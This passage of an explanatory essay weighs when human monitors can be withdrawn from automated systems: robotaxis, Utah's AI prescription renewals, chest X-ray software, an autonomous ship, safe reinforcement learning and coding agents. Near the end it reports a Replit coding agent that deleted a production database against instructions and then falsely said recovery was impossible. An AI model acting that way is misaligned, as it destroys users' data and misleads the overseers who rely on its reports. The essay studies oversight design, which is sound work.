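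The collision-avoidance tests compare the software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, a demanding standard that few people meet all the time. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in simulated versions of fatal crashes in Arizona, its software avoided 75% of collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5%. But the tests measure how the car responds to dangers that others create. A monitor is most valuable when the software itself creates the danger, such as by misreading a pedestrian on an empty street, and the tests provide little evidence of how often that happens.

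Waymo's criteria are useful to other developers as a list of questions. Outsiders can't use them to check a particular decision, because the company doesn't publish all its pass marks and results. Applying the criteria also takes judgment, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Waymo's long driverless record suggests the process has worked well so far, but a company without Waymo's data or staff could use the same criteria and approve a much worse car.

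Before launching driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, Aurora regularly announced what share of its safety case for that route it had completed. The safety case makes five main claims about the truck, that it is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Each is divided into more detailed claims that need evidence. Aurora declared the safety case finished in April 2025.

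Such a percentage shows progress but doesn't measure safety. If 99% of the claims have evidence and the missing 1% concerns stopped vehicles on the highway, the truck isn't close to ready. Aurora also published an indicator of how much of its driving needed no help on the road. This indicator could include miles on which a person had intervened, if later analysis showed that the help had been unnecessary. That is a sensible way to avoid counting precautionary interventions against the system, but it makes the indicator depend on Aurora's own simulations of what would have happened without them.

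Tesla appears to have published no comparable release criteria. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor that month. The amount of training data can't serve as a release criterion because it measures how much driving the software has learned from, not how often it still fails. In California, Tesla would have to submit a safety case and complete the supervised miles before testing a car with nobody in the driving seat.

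## Supervised periods in medicine, shipping and software agents

The withdrawal rule for road vehicles also works in other fields if we replace the mile with a prescription, a voyage or a software command. Checking is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents costs more than the checker's time. But evidence accumulates at very different speeds across fields, and in some fields people can check the system's work after it has acted. A doctor checking an automated prescription has minutes and can often correct a mistake the next day, while a safety driver has only seconds to act and can't undo a crash.

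### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic handles renewals of about 190 common drugs. Patients answer questions about side effects and changes in their health, and the software either recommends a renewal or refers them to a doctor. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the software.

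The trial has three phases, and in the first a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Published accounts disagree about how long that phase lasts. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same number and adds that doctors will later sample about 10% of renewals. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals doctors review afterwards. *JAMA Health Forum*'s *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients. The difference is large, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug.

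Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that doctors still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, nine months into the trial. If the limit is 250 patients in total, either the service has averaged fewer than one new patient a day or reaching the limit isn't enough to end the phase. The second explanation is plausible because, according to Origo, the authorities will allow more independence only if earlier results justify it. Unless the state extends the agreement, the trial could end before the software renews any prescription without a doctor's approval.

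A count of 250 renewals would be a weak criterion in any case. If doctors found no harmful error in 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident only that such errors occur in fewer than 1.2% of renewals. Suppose a two-minute review by a doctor costs $5, the doctor catches 80% of harmful errors, and the average harmful error costs $10,000. Reviewing every renewal is then worthwhile until harmful errors occur in fewer than one in 1,600 renewals. The state would need about 4,800 renewals without a harmful error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

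Doctronic has a financial reason to end the review sooner, because it charges patients only $4 per renewal. Its terms of service also limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If $200 were all the company had to pay for an error, dropping the review would save it money once harmful errors fell below one in 32 renewals. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the limit not apply to renewals and that Doctronic delete a clause denying liability for malpractice.

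### What the doctors' reviews measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed these disputed cases and usually agreed with the software, so at least one doctor supported 97% of its recommendations.

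The 97% score is too favorable to the software. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could only raise the score. A second doctor might also have had concerns about some of the renewals that the first approved. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent review.

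The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state welcomed this caution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier agreement rate will no longer describe the software in use, just as updates to a test car make its earlier results out of date.

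The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the trial. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between doctors and the software as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. These results are encouraging, but harm from a renewal might take months to show up, and nobody may connect it with the software, whereas a safety driver's employer nearly always learns of a collision.

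A more serious weakness is that the doctor may be missing the same information as the software. The software has the pharmacy's record of which drugs were dispensed, but that record doesn't show whether the patient's kidneys have since deteriorated. The state acknowledged in its May memo that such information matters most for the chronic conditions in the trial. A doctor who reads only what the software collected can notice that a test result is missing but can't know what it would have shown. The miss probability for such errors could therefore be high no matter how carefully the doctor reads.

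The memo recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment. It argues that a requirement would exclude many people, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care doctor, and that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with equally little information. Comparing the software with ordinary practice is reasonable, but the memo also notes that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person and may remember them.

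The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in April that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and called for the trial's immediate suspension. The state refused, partly because doctors were still reviewing everything. Their review answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later ones, in which renewals would go out before a doctor saw them. The state also points to the harm from delay. Patients not taking their medicines may contribute to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But the first phase provides most of the benefit of faster renewals as long as the software answers patients quickly and a doctor approves its recommendation within hours.

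The state has begun to set different rules for different drugs. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the trial. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. If a harmful error with one of these drugs costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold for dropping the doctor's review falls to a tenth of its earlier level, or one harmful error in 16,000 renewals, so it makes little sense to use the same count of 250 for every drug.

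Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more medical trials that Utah announced in October 2026. One, from August AI, also covers refills and will move from review in advance to review afterwards. In another, Nolla Health's software will issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments, not only renewals. The trial covers only certain drugs applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to stop.

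### Reading chest X-rays without a radiologist

Developers of X-ray software can do much of their testing before the software affects any patient. They can run it on hospitals' large archives of X-rays that radiologists have already read. This test is more informative than shadow driving because an X-ray stays the same whether a radiologist or the software reads it.

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit described introducing it at each hospital in three stages. The software first reads the hospital's past X-rays, then radiologists check its reports on new ones, and finally it reports alone on those it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist.

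In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested AI software on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists determined what each X-ray showed. The software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (0.9%), while the hospitals' original reports had missed 28%, although many of those abnormalities were minor. Among X-rays with critical findings, the software missed one of 617 (0.2%) and the original reports missed 6.5%.

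The software achieves this by being very cautious. It recognized only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it could have reported on 7.8% of all patients without a radiologist. For those patients, adding a radiologist might prevent few errors and could introduce false alarms. The study doesn't support withdrawing radiologists from the other 92%. The developer of an autonomous car can't select cases this narrowly, because a trip that the car's software rates as easy at the start may become difficult halfway through.

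### The crewed trial of the Yara Birkeland

The *Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship that carries fertilizer from a factory in southern Norway to a port a few miles away. The fertilizer company Yara announced the ship in 2017 and planned to sail it with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020. The ship instead entered commercial service in 2022, and Yara planned a two-year trial with a crew on board. The crew was still on board when those two years ended in 2024.

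A fixed period is a poor criterion for a ship that makes few voyages. Even one voyage every working day adds up to only about 500 in two years. If none of them had a dangerous failure, the operator could be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once in 167 voyages. Keeping the crew past the planned date was therefore the cautious choice, whatever the reason.

A ship's crew usually has more time to react than a safety driver. At 6 knots, a ship moves about 185 meters a minute, so it travels only about three meters during a one-second delay on a remote connection. Remote supervision is therefore much more practical at sea than on a city street. But ships take a long time to stop or turn, so a supervisor has to notice trouble early, and on a quiet route that means paying attention for hours when nothing is happening. Crews also moor the ship and deal with breakdowns. An operator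 has to automate those jobs or move them ashore before removing the crew, even if the navigation software is ready.

### Replacing the monitor with a classifier

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a program to replace a human monitor. The monitor oversaw programs that were learning Atari games by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The monitor checked each action before the program took it and blocked any that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to imitate these decisions. Once the classifier was accurate enough, it took over the blocking and the person left.

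The experiment used invented catastrophes. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was the program shooting its own shields. After a human phase of about four hours, the classifier prevented every catastrophe in these two games. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the classifier made catastrophes much rarer but did not eliminate them. A likely reason is that the program can lose a life in many ways, while a paddle near the bottom of the screen always looks much the same.

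The length of the human phase follows from a simple formula:

human time = time per judgment × number of judgments

The classifier needs examples of catastrophes, so the supervised period must be longer when catastrophes are rarer, as with road tests. If it needs 100 examples and one action in 200 is catastrophic, the person must judge 20,000 actions, which takes 4.4 hours at 0.8 seconds each. If only one action in 200,000 is catastrophic, the person must judge 20 million, which takes more than two years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments because it would need too much human labor.

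Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, shortened the human phase by making catastrophes more common. They sometimes started the program near obstacles, and they hid the penalty for hitting them so that the program didn't quickly learn to stay away. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds, because the person only had to say whether the program had hit an obstacle. The human phase lasted about three hours (roughly 108,000 judgments) in two simple simulations and about five hours (roughly 180,000 judgments) for a simulated four-legged robot. A car developer could collect examples this way in simulation or on a closed course, but not on public roads.

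Xu and colleagues also had to make sure the program blocked dangerous actions early enough. In one version of a simulation, a puck can stop within one step, and in a second version it needs about 13. A classifier that examines only the next action works in the first version but blocks too late in the second. They therefore had the program predict several steps ahead and check whether the predicted path was safe. If it wasn't, a planning program chose a different action. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions, while their adaptation of the 2017 method succeeded only in the first.

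In these experiments, the classifier has to stay in place even after the person leaves. Programs trained with penalties alone kept causing catastrophes even after their performance had leveled off, partly because they forgot what they had learned about dangers they no longer encountered. An operator who removed the classifier because it rarely blocked anything could bring the catastrophes back. In more recent work on robots, *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but a human can still take over.

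### How users relax their approval of software agents

A software agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or using other tools. Coding agents typically request the user's permission before a step that could do damage. Users can also turn on automatic approval and either watch the agent work or do something else.

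Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next.

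The increase in interruptions may not mean that experienced users catch more errors. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone, or they may have become complacent, as people do with other reliable automation. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through.

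Automatic approval also reduces the time a user has to review each command. An agent that needs permission waits until the user responds, but with automatic approval, a command can finish before the user has read it. The user's role therefore shifts from that of a doctor reviewing a prescription to something closer to that of a safety driver. Each user, rather than a developer or regulator, decides when to end the supervised period, usually without any record of the agent's failure rate.

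### When a review is worth its cost

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, model a business process in which an agent handles some steps and passes others to a person. Let a be the cost of a step the agent handles, h the cost of a step a person handles, C the cost of an error and e the chance that the agent makes one. If the agent handles the step, the expected cost is a + eC. Their cost equations therefore imply that a person should handle it when

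eC > h − a

If a person costs $5 more per step than the agent and an error costs $200, a person should handle every step on which the agent has more than a 2.5% chance of error. If the chance is the same for all steps, the company should review all of them or none. This is the withdrawal rule for cars with a perfect monitor. If reviewers miss one error in five, the threshold rises to about 3.1%.

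Small error rates add up over a process with many steps. Pal and Bhattacharya used a multinational company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases, averaging 6.3 recorded events. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, about 12% of 6.3-step cases will contain an error. Under the rule above, the agent should still work alone because its 2% error rate is below the threshold. But a manager who hears only "98% accurate" could be surprised by how many purchases go wrong.

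The company also needs enough past examples to estimate e. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each step in more detail, including the value of the purchase, 12.5% of the decisions belonged to types that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the log. They would send a step to a person if it is rare in the log, if the next action is hard to predict or if a lot of money is involved. Their estimates of accuracy were within 3.4 percentage points of the simulated agent's actual accuracy on average. If the threshold is 2.5%, a step with an estimated error rate of 1% could therefore easily have a true error rate above the threshold.

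### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple rule treats each error as a separate event, but an agent can build on its own mistakes. If a coding agent misreads a failed test, it may edit the wrong file and then misinterpret the result of that edit. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

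current rate = normal rate + the remaining effect of each past incident

Suppose that an error raises the chance of another by 5 percentage points at the next step, and that this increase shrinks by a tenth each step after that. One error then directly leads to an average of 0.5 more, those lead to 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two including the first. If each error costs $200, missing the first one costs $400 on average. The error probability at which a $5 review breaks even therefore falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

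The need for review also changes from step to step. If the agent's normal error rate is 0.1%, nobody needs to check it most of the time. Right after an error, the rate is 5.1%, and it stays above 1.25% for 14 steps. A person should therefore review those 14 steps and then let the agent work alone again. In a car program, an operator decides to withdraw the monitor once for each set of conditions, while supervision of a software agent can end and resume several times in an afternoon.

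Yan and colleagues found some evidence that incidents cluster. They fitted their model to recorded sessions of coding agents and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Including past incidents improved its predictions by the equivalent of about 21% more probability per incident. Including past failures also improved predictions in a second dataset, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

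Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent will make several errors on a hard task even if none of them affects the rest. Taking over after an error makes sense either way, because the error is a warning that more may follow. But a review prevents further errors only if one error causes others, as Yan and colleagues assume. They tested their method for choosing when to take over only in simulations built on that assumption, where it did better than permanent human control or permanent autonomy.

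Their model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. This is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because an agent working alone may make an error that nobody sees. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A user who relied on the agent's reports would have learned of the deletion but might have given up on recoverable data. Automated tests, independent logs and occasional random checks would give a supervisor better information.

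### Reversibility, time and the number of trials

| System | Can people reverse an error? | Time to review | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robotaxis in a city | Not after a collision | About two seconds | 16,000 miles |
| Prescription renewals | Often, if someone notices soon | Minutes before, or days after | Few so far in Utah |
| Chest X-rays | Often, if someone rereads the image in time | Minutes | Hundreds at a large hospital, plus the archive |
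| A container ship | Not after a collision or grounding | Usually minutes | One or two voyages |
| A program learning a game | Yes, by restarting | As long as necessary | Hundreds of thousands of actions |
| A coding agent | Usually, if backups exist | Unlimited before approval, seconds afterwards | Up to thousands of actions per user |

A clean record becomes informative sooner when trials are more frequent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. That takes more than eight years for a ship that makes one voyage a day, ten days for a hospital with 300 X-rays a day, and five minutes for a person judging game actions at 0.1 seconds each. These trials aren't equivalent, since a voyage contains hours of navigation and an X-ray is a single decision, but that difference is too small to make up for the gap in time. An operator with few trials has to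 rely more on simulation and engineering evidence, or accept a very long supervised period.

When people can reverse an error, vetting can include an intermediate stage that road vehicles lack, in which the system acts first and a person checks its work afterwards, as in the later phases of Utah's trials. Users no longer wait for the check, which still produces evidence about every decision. Evidence usually stops when the monitors are withdrawn, but here doctors can keep reviewing a random sample for as long as they like. The review has to come soon enough for a doctor who finds a dangerous prescription renewal to phone the patient, which is possible the next day but may be too late after two months.

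An operator of software agents can decide separately for each action whether to require human approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the estimate is right, requiring approval only for those would stop the agent about once in 125 actions. A language model classified the actions, and a mistaken label could let a destructive command through, so backups and limited permissions are still necessary. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A user can restore a wrongly edited file in seconds, but that won't fix a week of work that other people have since based on it.
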